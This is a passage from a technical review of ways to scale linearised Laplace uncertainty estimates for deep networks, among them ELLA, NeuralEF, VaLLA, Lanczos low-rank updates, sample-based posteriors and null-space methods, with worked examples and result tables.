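$$\Sigma(x_*)=\frac1\lambda\Big[\kappa(x_*,x_*)-\kappa(x_*,X)\big(\kappa(X,X)+\lambda\Lambda_X^{-1}\big)^{-1}\kappa(X,x_*)\Big].$$

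Here $X$ denotes the training inputs, and $\Lambda_X$ is block-diagonal with blocks $\Lambda_n$. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction from the data. In the one-weight model $f=wx$ with training inputs 1 and 2, the first term at $x_*=3$ is 9 and the second is 7.5. The difference is 1.5, as in the weight-space calculation.

The matrix to invert now has $NC$ rows, 500,000 for CIFAR-10. Immer and colleagues had reduced it by treating the $C$ outputs as independent and using a random subset of the training points. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, call this effective in some cases but heuristic. They start instead from an approximate factorisation of the kernel. Suppose that $\kappa(x,x')\approx\psi(x)\psi(x')^\top$, where $\psi(x)$ is a $C\times K$ matrix holding the values of $K$ basis functions.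 Then the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma(x_*)\approx\psi(x_*)\,P_K^{-1}\,\psi(x_*)^\top,\qquad P_K=\sum_{n=1}^N\psi(x_n)^\top\Lambda_n\psi(x_n)+\lambda I .$$

This is the weight-space formula with $\psi$ in place of the Jacobian, so $K$ basis functions replace the $D$ weights and the matrix to invert is $K\times K$. The formula also doesn't require inverting $\Lambda_n$, which is singular under a softmax.

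### Two constructions that share a name

Researchers use "low-rank" for two different Gaussians over the weights, which agree about the directions they keep and disagree about all the others.

Write $\Gamma=\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n$ for the GGN, so that $P=\Gamma+\lambda I$. A low-rank update keeps the $K$ leading eigenvectors $u_k$ of $\Gamma$, with eigenvalues $S_k$, and sets the others to zero. The precision is $U\,\mathrm{diag}(S)\,U^\top+\lambda I$, where the $u_k$ are the columns of $U$, and the predictive covariance is

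$$\frac1\lambda J(x_*)J(x_*)^\top-\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{S_k}{\lambda(\lambda+S_k)}\,\big(J(x_*)u_k\big)\big(J(x_*)u_k\big)^\top .$$

Every direction outside the kept ones has the prior's variance $1/\lambda$. The *laplax* library of Weber and colleagues implements this construction.

*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* uses a subspace posterior, $w=\hat w+V\mu$, despite the words "Low Rank" in its title, and checks it against the full posterior where that fits in memory. If the $K$ columns of $V$ are orthonormal, the covariance over the weights is $V(V^\top\Gamma V+\lambda I)^{-1}V^\top$, and every direction orthogonal to their span has zero variance.

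For the linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with its 100 examples at $(1,1)$, the low-rank update and the subspace posterior both keep the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. At the new input $(1,-1)$, the low-rank update gives the exact variance, 2, while the subspace posterior gives 0.

The next table shows the variance along one direction that an approximation has dropped, with prior precision 1.

| GGN eigenvalue along the direction | Full posterior | Low-rank update | Subspace posterior |
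|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

A low-rank update is accurate once it includes every eigenvalue that is large compared with the prior precision $\lambda$, so the required rank depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the network. A subspace posterior loses the most accuracy when it drops directions that the data barely constrain.

At prediction time, the first term of the low-rank update requires the whole Jacobian at $x_*$, which takes $C$ backward passes, while the subspace posterior needs only $J(x_*)V$. Forward-mode differentiation computes one column of that product in a single forward pass, alongside the ordinary output, so the number of passes depends on $K$ rather than on the number of classes.

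One can avoid the Jacobian in the low-rank update by sampling. Weber and colleagues turn a vector $z$ of $D$ independent standard normal numbers into a sample from the posterior by computing

$$\lambda^{-1/2}z+U\,\mathrm{diag}\big((S_k+\lambda)^{-1/2}-\lambda^{-1/2}\big)\,U^\top z,$$

which takes only inner products with the stored eigenvectors. The same eigenvalues give the determinant that the marginal likelihood requires, $\log\det P=D\log\lambda+\sum_k\log(1+S_k/\lambda)$. Trying a new prior precision therefore takes almost no computation.

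### Finding the leading directions with Lanczos iterations

$\Gamma$ is too big to store for a large network, but multiplying it by a vector is straightforward. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the procedure. For each data point $n$, a forward-mode pass gives $J_nv$, a small matrix product gives $\Lambda_nJ_nv$, and a backward pass gives $J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_nv$. Summing these products over the data gives $\Gamma v$ without forming $\Gamma$ or a Jacobian.

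The Lanczos algorithm finds approximate eigenvectors from such products alone:

1. Start from a random vector $q_1$ of length 1.
2. Compute $\Gamma q_1$. Record $a_1=q_1^\top\Gamma q_1$, the part that points along $q_1$, and subtract it. The remainder has length $b_1$, and dividing by $b_1$ gives $q_2$.
3. Multiply $\Gamma$ by the newest vector, subtract the parts along that vector and the one before it, and rescale the remainder to get the next vector. In exact arithmetic the remainder is already perpendicular to all the older vectors.
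4. After $l$ steps, put the numbers $a_i$ on the diagonal of an $l\times l$ matrix $T$ and the numbers $b_i$ next to the diagonal. The largest eigenvalues of $T$ approximate those of $\Gamma$. Multiplying the matrix of vectors $q_i$ by the eigenvectors of $T$ gives approximate eigenvectors of $\Gamma$.

Repeated multiplication by $\Gamma$ amplifies the directions with large eigenvalues, so a few dozen steps can find the leading ones. Practitioners run more steps than the number of directions they want, because the last eigenvalues to emerge are the least accurate.

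Rounding errors gradually destroy the perpendicularity that step 3 relies on, and the algorithm starts producing duplicates of eigenvectors it has already found. The usual remedy is to keep all the earlier vectors in memory and subtract the new vector's components along them at every step. For ResNet-18 each vector takes 45 megabytes, so 40 steps take about 1.8 gigabytes. A low-memory version stores only the most recent vectors but is less accurate.

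Each step goes through the whole training set, so 40 steps on CIFAR-10 take two million products, each with a forward and a backward pass. Weber and colleagues also offer LOBPCG, another iterative eigenvalue method, but report that Lanczos typically needs far fewer products. The resulting matrix is close to the best possible one of its rank. *Calibrating your confidence* notes that keeping the top $K$ eigenvectors gives the smallest error of any rank-$K$ approximation, in every matrix norm that rotations leave unchanged.

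### ELLA: a few basis functions from sampled gradients

Deng, Zhou and Zhu's accelerated method, ELLA, builds the basis functions from a random sample of the training data. It uses the Nyström method, which estimates the main components of a large kernel matrix from a small block of it.

1. Draw $M$ training inputs at random, and for each one draw one of the $C$ outputs at random. Compute the gradient of that output with respect to all the weights, and stack the gradients into an $M\times D$ matrix $\tilde J$.
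2. Form the $M\times M$ matrix $\tilde J\tilde J^\top$ of inner products between gradients. Find its $K$ largest eigenvalues $\rho_k$ and their eigenvectors $e_k$.
3. Convert each eigenvector into a direction in weight space, $v_k=\tilde J^\top e_k/\sqrt{\rho_k}$, and store these $K$ vectors. The gradients in $\tilde J$ are no longer needed.
4. Define the $k$-th basis function as $\psi_k(x)=J(x)v_k$, the derivative of the network's outputs along that direction.
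5. Go through the training set once, evaluating the basis functions on each example, and add up the $K\times K$ matrix $P_K$. Invert it.
6. At a new input, evaluate the basis functions and return a Gaussian with mean $f(x_*,\hat w)$ and covariance $\psi(x_*)P_K^{-1}\psi(x_*)^\top$.

On the two-weight network, a single sampled gradient at $x=1$ gives $\tilde J=(1,1)$, $\rho_1=2$ and $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so $\psi_1(x)=\sqrt2\,x$ and $P_K=201$. The predictive variance at $x=1$ is $2/201=0.00995$, the same as under the full posterior.

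In the image experiments, Deng, Zhou and Zhu set $M=2{,}000$ and $K=20$. Fitting takes 2,000 forward and backward passes, the eigendecomposition of a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, and one scan of the training set with 20 forward-mode passes per image, which is a million passes on CIFAR-10. Storing the 2,000 gradients would take about 90 gigabytes for ResNet-18, so they recompute gradients when needed. The 20 directions take about 900 megabytes, as much as 20 copies of the network.

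Prediction with ELLA takes 20 forward-mode passes per input, while computing the exact Jacobian on ImageNet takes 1,000 backward passes. Deng, Zhou and Zhu found ELLA much faster than Laplace methods that cover all layers when they tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and slightly slower than a variational method that averages 20 sampled networks. They also fitted it to ResNets and a vision transformer on ImageNet, where the Laplace library's versions ran out of memory or took too long to fit.

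ELLA derives its formula from the kernel, but because the vectors $v_k$ are orthonormal, the result is a subspace posterior with $V=(v_1,\dots,v_K)$. Deng, Zhou and Zhu describe ELLA as implicitly a sparse Gaussian process, citing a 2021 proof that the Nyström method and sparse variational Gaussian processes are equivalent. However, the predictive variances differ, because a standard sparse variational Gaussian process adds back the prior variance that its inducing points leave unexplained, and ELLA's formula has no such term.

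### What ELLA's error bound guarantees

Deng, Zhou and Zhu prove a bound for the case $M=K$, where the number of samples is also the rank. Let $\mathcal E$ be the spectral norm (the largest stretch a matrix applies to any vector) of the difference between ELLA's covariance over the weights and the full posterior's. Then

$$\mathcal E\le\frac{c_\Lambda}{\lambda^2}\,\mathcal E'+\frac1\lambda,$$

where $c_\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on the loss and $\mathcal E'$ is the error of the Nyström approximation to the kernel matrix. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that error satisfies

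$$\mathcal E'\le\tilde\rho_{M+1}+\frac{NC}{\sqrt M}\,c_\kappa\Big(2+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Here $\tilde\rho_{M+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue that a rank-$M$ approximation of the full kernel matrix must leave out, and $c_\kappa$ is the full matrix's largest diagonal entry. More samples reduce both terms, but halving the second takes four times as many.

Deng, Zhou and Zhu conclude that ELLA has theoretical guarantees, but their bound on $\mathcal E$ never falls below $1/\lambda$, which the error cannot exceed at any rank. The data can only reduce the prior's variance, so both covariances have eigenvalues between 0 and $1/\lambda$, and the difference between two such matrices has a spectral norm of at most $1/\lambda$. An approximation that gave every weight zero variance would also satisfy the bound. The bound on $\mathcal E'$ is informative about the kernel matrix, but the evidence that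 ELLA is close to the full posterior is experimental.

### NeuralEF: learning the basis functions

*NeuralEF* (Deng, Shi and Zhu, 2022) had already approximated the same kernel using its eigenfunctions, which are the ideal basis functions and are analogous to a matrix's eigenvectors. The standard Nyström method evaluates eigenfunctions at a new input by computing the kernel between that input and every sampled point, which takes too much computation for a neural tangent kernel. *NeuralEF* instead trains $k$ separate networks $h_1,\dots,h_k$ to output the eigenfunctions directly.

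Let $R_{ij}$ be the average of $h_i(x)\,\kappa(x,x')\,h_j(x')$ over pairs of training inputs. For a scalar kernel, network $j$ maximises

$$R_{jj}-\sum_{i<j}\frac{R_{ij}^2}{R_{ii}},$$

subject to its squared output averaging 1 over the data. The first network therefore looks for the eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty pushes each later one away from those before it. Deng, Shi and Zhu prove that the version with strict orthogonality recovers the eigenfunctions in order, and that $R_{jj}$ converges to the eigenvalue. A final layer rescales each batch of outputs to enforce the normalisation.

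Training needs kernel values but no Jacobians. Deng, Shi and Zhu perturb the weights slightly in random directions, run the network again and use the scaled changes in its outputs as random features. An accurate estimate can take more than 1,000 perturbations, which is acceptable during training but too many for every prediction, so they train networks to summarise the result. The learned functions, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, replace $\psi$ in the formula with $P_K$.

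Training with $k=10$ on CIFAR-10 took half a day. Prediction then takes one forward pass through the original network and ten through the learned networks. ELLA avoids both the training and the repeated kernel evaluations, because step 3 reduces the sum over sampled points to a single vector $v_k$.

At unfamiliar inputs, ELLA's basis functions are still exact derivatives of the original network, while NeuralEF's are extrapolations by other networks, which the training objective does not constrain away from the training data. Deng, Shi and Zhu also note that the number of networks in NeuralEF grows with the rank, that the method has trouble with eigenvalues below about one per cent of the largest, and that the kernel's own settings are difficult to tune.

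### VaLLA: inducing points for the variance only

Ortega, Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keep the Gaussian process and summarise the training set instead of the kernel. Their method, VaLLA, represents the training data with a small set of inputs $Z$, called inducing points. Standard sparse Gaussian processes use these points to compute both the predicted mean and the variance, but a few dozen points cannot reproduce a trained network's predictions, so accuracy may fall. VaLLA uses a dual formulation of Gaussian processes that separates the mean from the variance, so the mean is the original network's output and the inducing points affect only the variance.

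With $\bar\kappa=\kappa/\lambda$ for the prior covariance and $A$ for a learned positive semi-definite matrix, the predictive covariance is

$$\bar\kappa(x_*,x_*)-\bar\kappa(x_*,Z)\big(A^{-1}+\bar\kappa(Z,Z)\big)^{-1}\bar\kappa(Z,x_*).$$

This is the exact formula if $Z$ is the whole training set and $A=\Lambda_X$, and it reduces to the prior if there are no inducing points. Like the low-rank update, VaLLA therefore keeps the prior variance in directions that the inducing points do not cover. The first term again requires the full Jacobian at $x_*$, so prediction still depends on $C$, unlike in ELLA.

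VaLLA learns its approximation by gradient steps on small batches, and the computation per step does not depend on the size of the training set. Ortega and colleagues report that total training time grows more slowly than the number of examples. ELLA scans the training data, which takes time proportional to the number of examples unless the user stops the scan early.

### How quality changes with rank

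Deng, Zhou and Zhu measured fidelity on a convolutional network with 29,034 weights and 2,000 MNIST training images, about the largest problem on which they could compute the full posterior's predictive covariance. They varied the number of samples $M$ from 4 to 2,000 and the number of basis functions $K$ from 4 to $M$, and recorded the average relative error of ELLA's covariance on 256 other MNIST images. The error always fell as $K$ increased. It also fell as $M$ increased with $K$ fixed, so it is better to estimate a few basis functions from many gradients. They chose 16 to 32 basis functions as a compromise between error and memory. On CIFAR-10, 20 to 30 were enough for a good NLL.

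The error in the kernel matrix fell faster than the error in the predictive covariance. Deng, Zhou and Zhu see this as reflecting their theorem, but the table of dropped directions gives a simpler reason. Directions with large eigenvalues dominate the kernel matrix, and the data leave little variance along them. Much of the remaining uncertainty lies along directions with small eigenvalues, which a rank of 20 cuts off. The test images were ordinary digits, so the experiment does not show how many directions an unfamiliar input would need.

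The tail also seems to limit NeuralEF. Deng, Shi and Zhu trained a ResNet-20 to tell aeroplanes from cars and compared the learned kernel with the exact one. The ten leading eigenvalues were close to the true ones, but the kernel matrix for 128 test images was distorted. They suspect a long tail of smaller eigenvalues that ten functions cannot capture. Ten random features did even worse with about the same computation. A spectrum can decay fast and still have a long tail, since thousands of small eigenvalues can add up to a large share of the total. A low-rank update tolerates such a tail if the tail eigenvalues are below $\lambda$, whereas a subspace posterior discards the tail whatever its eigenvalues.

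When Deng, Zhou and Zhu fitted ELLA to growing random subsets of CIFAR-10, test NLL first fell and then rose. They call this overfitting, attribute it to linearised Laplace in general, and recommend ending the pass over the training data when validation NLL starts to rise. Tuning the prior precision on the marginal likelihood reduced but did not remove the problem for last-layer Laplace. But both methods they tested, ELLA and last-layer Laplace, confine uncertainty to a fixed set of directions, where the variance shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The full posterior would keep the prior's variance wherever the data give no information, so the overfitting may be due more to the restriction to a subspace than to linearised Laplace itself.

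There is less evidence about the number of inducing points. On a one-dimensional regression problem, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, Ortega and colleagues found that 20 inducing points gave error bars as good as or better than those of ELLA and the other shortcuts. They set the noise and prior variances of both methods to values that suited the full posterior, so the comparison isolates the covariance. ELLA's 20 basis functions were built from only 20 sampled locations, and the ablation in the ELLA paper suggests that a larger sample might have helped.

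Recent work has mostly returned to leading eigenvectors. The *laplax* library and *Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* both find them with matrix-free Lanczos iterations, which need no sampling of the training data. The enriched last layer of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues belongs with the kernel approximations. It uses last-layer features to predict the earlier layers' gradients, which amounts to a factorised neural tangent kernel whose basis functions are combinations of those features. For a network with one output and 512 features, the kernel has rank 512, compared with 20 for ELLA, and one ordinary forward pass evaluates all the basis functions. However, the basis can contain only functions that the last layer already computes.

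## The full covariance through samples and iterative solvers

Low-rank and kernel methods must choose which directions to keep. Some researchers instead keep the full linearised Laplace posterior and accept numerical error when computing with it. They argue that more computation reduces numerical error but not structural error, such as the error from KFAC ignoring correlations between layers. Prediction also doesn't need $P^{-1}$ itself, only the spread of the outputs, which can be estimated from a few dozen samples of the weights.

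The textbook way to draw such samples is to factorise $P$, which is impossible for ResNet-18. *Sampling-based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) instead draws each sample by stochastic gradient descent, which is also used to train the network.

### A posterior sample as a least-squares solution

For the linearised model, draw a random weight vector $\theta_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\lambda^{-1}I)$ from the prior and a noise vector $\varepsilon_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\Lambda_n^{-1})$ for each training example. Then minimise

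$$L(z)=\frac12\sum_{n=1}^N(J_nz-\varepsilon_n)^\top\Lambda_n(J_nz-\varepsilon_n)+\frac\lambda2\lVert z-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

This is regularised least squares with noise as the targets and a penalty that pulls the weights towards $\theta_0$ instead of zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives the minimiser

$$\zeta=P^{-1}\Big(\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n+\lambda\theta_0\Big).$$

The two terms in the bracket are independent, with covariances $\Gamma$ (the GGN) and $\lambda I$, which sum to $P$. So $\zeta$ has covariance $P^{-1}PP^{-1}=P^{-1}$, and $\hat w+\zeta$ is an exact sample from the posterior. In the one-weight model $f=wx$ with training inputs 1 and 2, the minimiser is $\zeta=(\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2+\theta_0)/6$. Its variance is $(1+4+1)/36=1/6$, which matches the direct calculation.

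Each gradient step takes one forward-mode pass and one backward pass per example, so the method never forms a Jacobian or a covariance matrix. Prediction takes one forward-mode pass per sample to compute $J(x_*)\zeta$, instead of one backward pass per class. Each sample is as large as the network, but 64 of them for ResNet-18 take up only 2.9 gigabytes.

### Moving the noise into the regulariser

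Nothing in the features predicts random noise, so gradients from small batches of $L$ vary a lot from batch to batch. Antorán and colleagues moved the noise into the regulariser:

$$L'(z)=\frac12\sum_{n=1}^Nz^\top J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_nz+\frac\lambda2\lVert z-\theta'\rVert^2,\qquad \theta'=\theta_0+\frac1\lambda\sum_{n=1}^NJ_n^\top\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n .$$

Expanding the squares shows that $L$ and $L'$ differ only by a constant, so they have the same minimiser. Computing $\theta'$ takes one pass over the data, and every later step uses the exact gradient of the regulariser. The product $\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n$ has covariance $\Lambda_n$, so one can draw it directly without inverting $\Lambda_n$.

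In the one-weight example, suppose the optimiser starts at $z=0$ and processes one training example at a time. The gradient of the data term of $L$ is $-2\varepsilon_1$ for the first training example and $-4\varepsilon_2$ for the second, while the gradient of the data term of $L'$ is zero for both.

Antorán and colleagues prove that $L'$ has the lower gradient variance at any starting point that is independent of the noise. At the solution, it has the lower variance if $2\lambda\gamma$ exceeds the sum of the GGN's eigenvalues $s_k$, where $\gamma=\sum_ks_k/(s_k+\lambda)$ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine better than the prior does. A digit classifier with 29,226 weights did not meet this condition, but $L'$ still gave more accurate samples, even with batches sixteen times smaller.

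### Monte Carlo error, early stopping and cost

With $S$ exact samples, the estimated variance of an output has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(S-1)}$. This is 37 per cent with 16 samples, 18 per cent with 64 and 4 per cent with 1,024, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

An error of this size has a limited effect on a classifier's probabilities. In the two-class example, a logit of 3 and a predictive variance of 4 give a probability of 0.87. A variance 18 per cent too high or too low moves the probability to 0.86 or 0.88, and an error of 37 per cent moves it to 0.84 or 0.89. The error matters more for ranking inputs by uncertainty. It also does not average out over a test set, because every prediction uses the same samples. A covariance estimated from $S$ samples has rank at most $S$, so 90 samples can represent at most 90 directions in ImageNet's 1,000-dimensional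 logit space.

Stopping the optimiser early adds a second error, which is systematic. Antorán and colleagues start each optimisation at the prior sample $\theta_0$. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the variance after $t$ steps along an eigenvector of the GGN with eigenvalue $s$ works out as

$$\frac1{s+\lambda}+r^2\Big(\frac1\lambda-\frac1{s+\lambda}\Big),\qquad r=\big(1-\eta(s+\lambda)\big)^t .$$

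The variance starts at the prior's $1/\lambda$ and falls towards the correct value, so an unfinished sample gives error bars that are too wide. (Starting at zero would make them too narrow.) Directions with large $s$ converge first, directions with $s=0$ are correct from the start, and those in between are slowest. For example, with $\lambda=1$, a largest eigenvalue of 200 and a step size of $1/201$, the variance along a direction with $s=1$ is 0.57 after 100 steps. The correct value is 0.50, and a low-rank update that had dropped the direction would give 1. Small batches also add noise, which Antorán and colleagues limit by lowering the step size during optimisation.

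In practice the optimiser doesn't have to get very close to the exact sample. On the digit classifier, predictions stopped getting closer to the exact ones once the squared distance between a sample and its exact counterpart fell to about half the exact sample's squared length. The remaining error presumably lay in directions that hardly affect the outputs. But the test images were ordinary digits, and the outputs for an unfamiliar input could be sensitive to those directions.

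Most of the computation goes into running one optimisation per sample. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Antorán and colleagues ran 20 passes over the data for each of 64 samples, or 1,280 passes in total. Training the network took 300 passes, and training an ensemble of five took 1,500. On ImageNet they had enough compute for only one pass per sample. Six samples in parallel took about eight hours on a TPU-v3 accelerator, so all 90 samples would take about five days at that rate. Selecting the prior precision, which also uses samples, took a further 26 hours for each of six rounds.

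### Fidelity and predictive quality

Antorán and colleagues tested how closely sampling matches the full posterior on three digit classifiers with 14,634, 29,226 and 46,024 weights. The last was the largest whose covariance matrix fitted on their GPU. All methods used the same prior precisions. With 64 samples, the predictions were closer to the full posterior's than those of KFAC or the diagonal approximation on all three networks. As the networks grew, sampling matched the full posterior more closely, while the other approximations drifted further from it.

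The larger networks had no exact reference, so the next comparison concerns predictive quality. It includes ordinary NLL and a joint NLL. For the joint score, the researchers picked two or five different test images, repeated them at random to make a batch of 10 or 40, and measured the NLL of all the labels together. This score penalises a model that treats the copies as independent for the same mistake on every copy. Good covariances reduce the penalty because they account for the fact that a model that is wrong about one copy is wrong about all of them. Lower is better for both scores.

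| Method | CIFAR-100, NLL | CIFAR-100, joint, 2 images | CIFAR-100, joint, 5 images | ImageNet, NLL | ImageNet, joint, 2 images | ImageNet, joint, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 1.40 | 13.97 | 55.89 | 0.936 | 9.35 | 37.42 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.90 | 6.86 | 31.07 | 0.815 | 6.70 | 26.94 |
| KFAC, all layers | 1.12 | 4.92 | 29.40 | 1.449 | 6.29 | 29.84 |
| KFAC, last layer | 1.06 | 5.41 | 26.50 | – | – | – |
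| Subnetwork | 1.21 | 8.38 | 34.91 | – | – | – |
| Sampled full covariance | 1.07 | 5.14 | 26.75 | 0.924 | 7.81 | 29.79 |
| Sampled, prior precision ten times lower | – | – | – | 0.917 | 5.61 | 21.98 |

On CIFAR-100, the sampled posterior had clearly better ordinary NLL than the MAP network but did worse than the ensemble. On heavily corrupted images, it did better than the ensemble and slightly better than KFAC. However, a last-layer KFAC posterior over 51,200 weights did as well as the full covariance over 11 million, with a small fraction of the computation. The last-layer and subnetwork methods had a small advantage because they used 50 held-out test images to tune their prior precision.

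The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes. Antorán Cabiscol believes it was the first Bayesian inference at this scale without assuming any independence between weights. The sampled posterior improved ordinary NLL by 0.012 over the MAP network, compared with 0.121 for the ensemble. ELLA, which keeps only about 20 directions, gained 0.014 on a different, slightly worse ResNet-50. The sampled posterior had the best joint scores only when the researchers set the prior precision by hand, which they did because the automatic procedure had not converged. At the value the procedure had reached, the ensemble beat the sampled posterior on all three ImageNet scores. The researchers had enough compute for only one run, so these differences have no error bars.

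### A reconstruction with 251,000 outputs

The method looks stronger in tomography, which reconstructs an image of an object's interior from X-ray measurements. Antorán and colleagues used a U-Net (a convolutional network that outputs an image) with 2.97 million weights to reconstruct a 501 × 501 pixel slice of a walnut from 7,680 measurements. Computing a Jacobian would take 251,000 backward passes, one for each pixel.

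With so few measurements, it is easier to solve for one number per measurement than one per weight. Let $\Phi$ be the Jacobian of the predicted measurements. With noise variance 1, the same sample equals

$$\zeta=\theta_0+\frac1\lambda\Phi^\top\Big(I+\frac1\lambda\Phi\Phi^\top\Big)^{-1}(\varepsilon-\Phi\theta_0).$$

This is Matheron's rule, from geostatistics, which turns a prior sample into a posterior sample by correcting its mismatch with the data. The researchers solved the system with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only matrix-vector products. A rank-400 approximation made the system easier to solve, which helped the method reach the target accuracy within ten steps.

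With 1,024 samples, the log-likelihood per pixel was 2.34, compared with 2.21 for an earlier linearised Laplace method that inverted the matrix directly and 0.03 for dropout. Selecting the prior precision took 12 minutes, compared with 21 hours for the direct method, and prediction took 14 minutes, compared with more than three hours. Doubling the measurements made the direct method infeasible but added only three minutes to prior selection with sampling. The higher likelihood may not be due to sampling, because only one round of prior selection was practical with the direct method, while the sampling method ran five. Even 1,024 samples did not give reliable covariances between pixels, so the researchers scored image patches with an estimate that halves every covariance and leaves the variances unchanged.

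### Directions that leave the training predictions unchanged

In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) also keep correlations between all the weights, but they change the posterior to make it easier to sample. They give the prior's variance $1/\lambda$ to every direction whose GGN eigenvalue is zero and no variance to the rest. The sampled weight changes therefore lie in the null space of the GGN and leave the linearised network's training predictions unchanged. ELLA does almost the opposite, keeping a few directions that affect the training outputs and fixing the others.

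On the linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with its 100 examples at $(1,1)$, this posterior gives the correct variance of 2 at the new input $(1,-1)$, but a variance of 0 at $(1,1)$, where the correct value is 0.00995. The approach fails when the data constrain every direction in weight space. The one-weight model, for example, has no null space, so its predictive variance is zero everywhere. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because the training data can constrain at most 500,000 of its 11.2 million directions. ImageNet has 1.2 billion training outputs, many more than ResNet-50 has weights, so a ResNet-50 trained on it may have no null space.

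Miani and colleagues bound the difference between their covariance and the full posterior's by $1/(\tau+\lambda)$, where $\tau$ is the GGN's smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The bound is tight for the linear model, where $\tau=200$. But trained networks have many tiny eigenvalues, and when $\tau$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, the bound is close to $1/\lambda$, which the difference cannot exceed anyway.

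They argue that the ordinary linearised posterior underfits, meaning that its average prediction on training data differs from the MAP network's. By that definition the linearised network does not underfit in regression, because its mean output is the MAP output. Their theorem concerns its variance at training inputs, which is positive and does soften the probabilities in classification. Zero variance at the training inputs suits data with almost no noise, and they say the case of noisy data is unresolved.

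### Alternating projections

Projecting a random vector onto the null space directly would mean inverting a matrix with $NC$ rows. Miani and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that John von Neumann published in 1949:

1. Draw a vector $v$ from the prior and split the training data into small batches.
2. For the first batch, with stacked Jacobian $J_b$, replace $v$ by $v-J_b^\top(J_bJ_b^\top)^{-1}J_bv$. This removes the part of $v$ that changes the batch's predictions, and the matrix to invert has only as many rows as the batch has outputs.
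3. Do the same for each of the other batches in turn. Each step partly undoes the earlier ones.
4. Repeat the whole cycle until $v$ stops changing, then add it to $\hat w$.

Each cycle shrinks the error by a constant factor that depends on the angles between the directions that different batches fix. When two batches each fix one direction in a plane, each cycle cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value if the directions are 60 degrees apart. If they are 10 degrees apart, 74 per cent of the error remains after ten cycles. Stopping early therefore leaves some variance at the training inputs. Each cycle takes about as much computation as a training epoch.

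Storing the inverted matrices takes at least $C^2$ numbers per image, or about 5 terabytes for ImageNet. When $C$ is large, Miani and colleagues therefore keep only each example's loss fixed, to first order, which leaves one constraint per example instead of $C$. This gives the null space of the empirical Fisher. Samples can still change a training prediction if the changes to its logits cancel in the loss.

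The damage shows in their results, which compare the two versions with the MAP network and last-layer Laplace.

| Test | MAP | Last layer | Predictions fixed | Loss fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.422 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 2.643 |
| Fashion-MNIST, NLL | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.325 | 1.529 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.863 |
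| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, AUROC | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

Fixing the predictions left NLL unchanged and improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fixing only the loss gave an NLL on CIFAR-10 worse than uniform guessing, which is the underfitting the method was meant to prevent. The researchers report that it improved calibration, but their ECE figures cannot be the standard measure, because they list 0.70 for a network with 89 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent average confidence, for which the standard ECE cannot exceed about 0.15.

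In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) give the directions that affect the training loss a small, separate variance, and learn it during training along with the variance of the directions that don't. Computing a full set of projections at every step would be too slow, so they update one sample batch by batch and mix in fresh noise as the weights change. They found that numerical errors in conjugate gradients made the projections inaccurate until they re-orthogonalised at every iteration. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-34 with 21.7 million weights reached an NLL of 0.403, against 0.481 for ordinary training. Because the method changes how the network is trained, it no longer adds error bars to a finished network while leaving its predictions unchanged.

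### Matrix-free software and the largest networks

All these methods treat the GGN as a function that takes a vector and returns a vector. The *laplax* library of Weber and colleagues provides this function for any model written in JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing, and lets users plug in their own solvers. In 2025 it did not yet have a built-in KFAC option. On the toy regression problem where the full matrix gave an NLL of 0.51, a low-rank version gave 0.50 and a full matrix over the last layer gave 0.45. Fifen and colleagues use the same kind of matrix-vector product to estimate the variance that a truncated Lanczos run leaves out, and then correct for it.

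The largest network for which these researchers sampled the ordinary full posterior was the ResNet-50, with 25 million weights. Miani and colleagues sampled the loss-fixed version for a slightly larger network, a vision transformer with 28 million weights trained on ImageNet. Using these samples lowered accuracy from 72.6 to 71.6 per cent and raised NLL from 1.358 to 1.427, while AUROC against photographs of places rose from 0.751 to 0.756.

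The largest figure, 200 million weights, comes from *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a doctoral thesis by Miani from November 2026. It describes a method that calculates an uncertainty score for each input without drawing samples. The score is the squared size of the input's Jacobian minus the part that lies along the GGN's leading directions, which the method stores in randomly compressed form. The method needs little more memory at prediction time than the network itself, but it uses a low-rank approximation rather than the full covariance. On a transformer trained on ImageNet with some classes held out, the score's AUROC was 0.83 for volcanoes but 0.37, worse than guessing, for odometers.

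## Whether a shortcut narrows or widens the error bars

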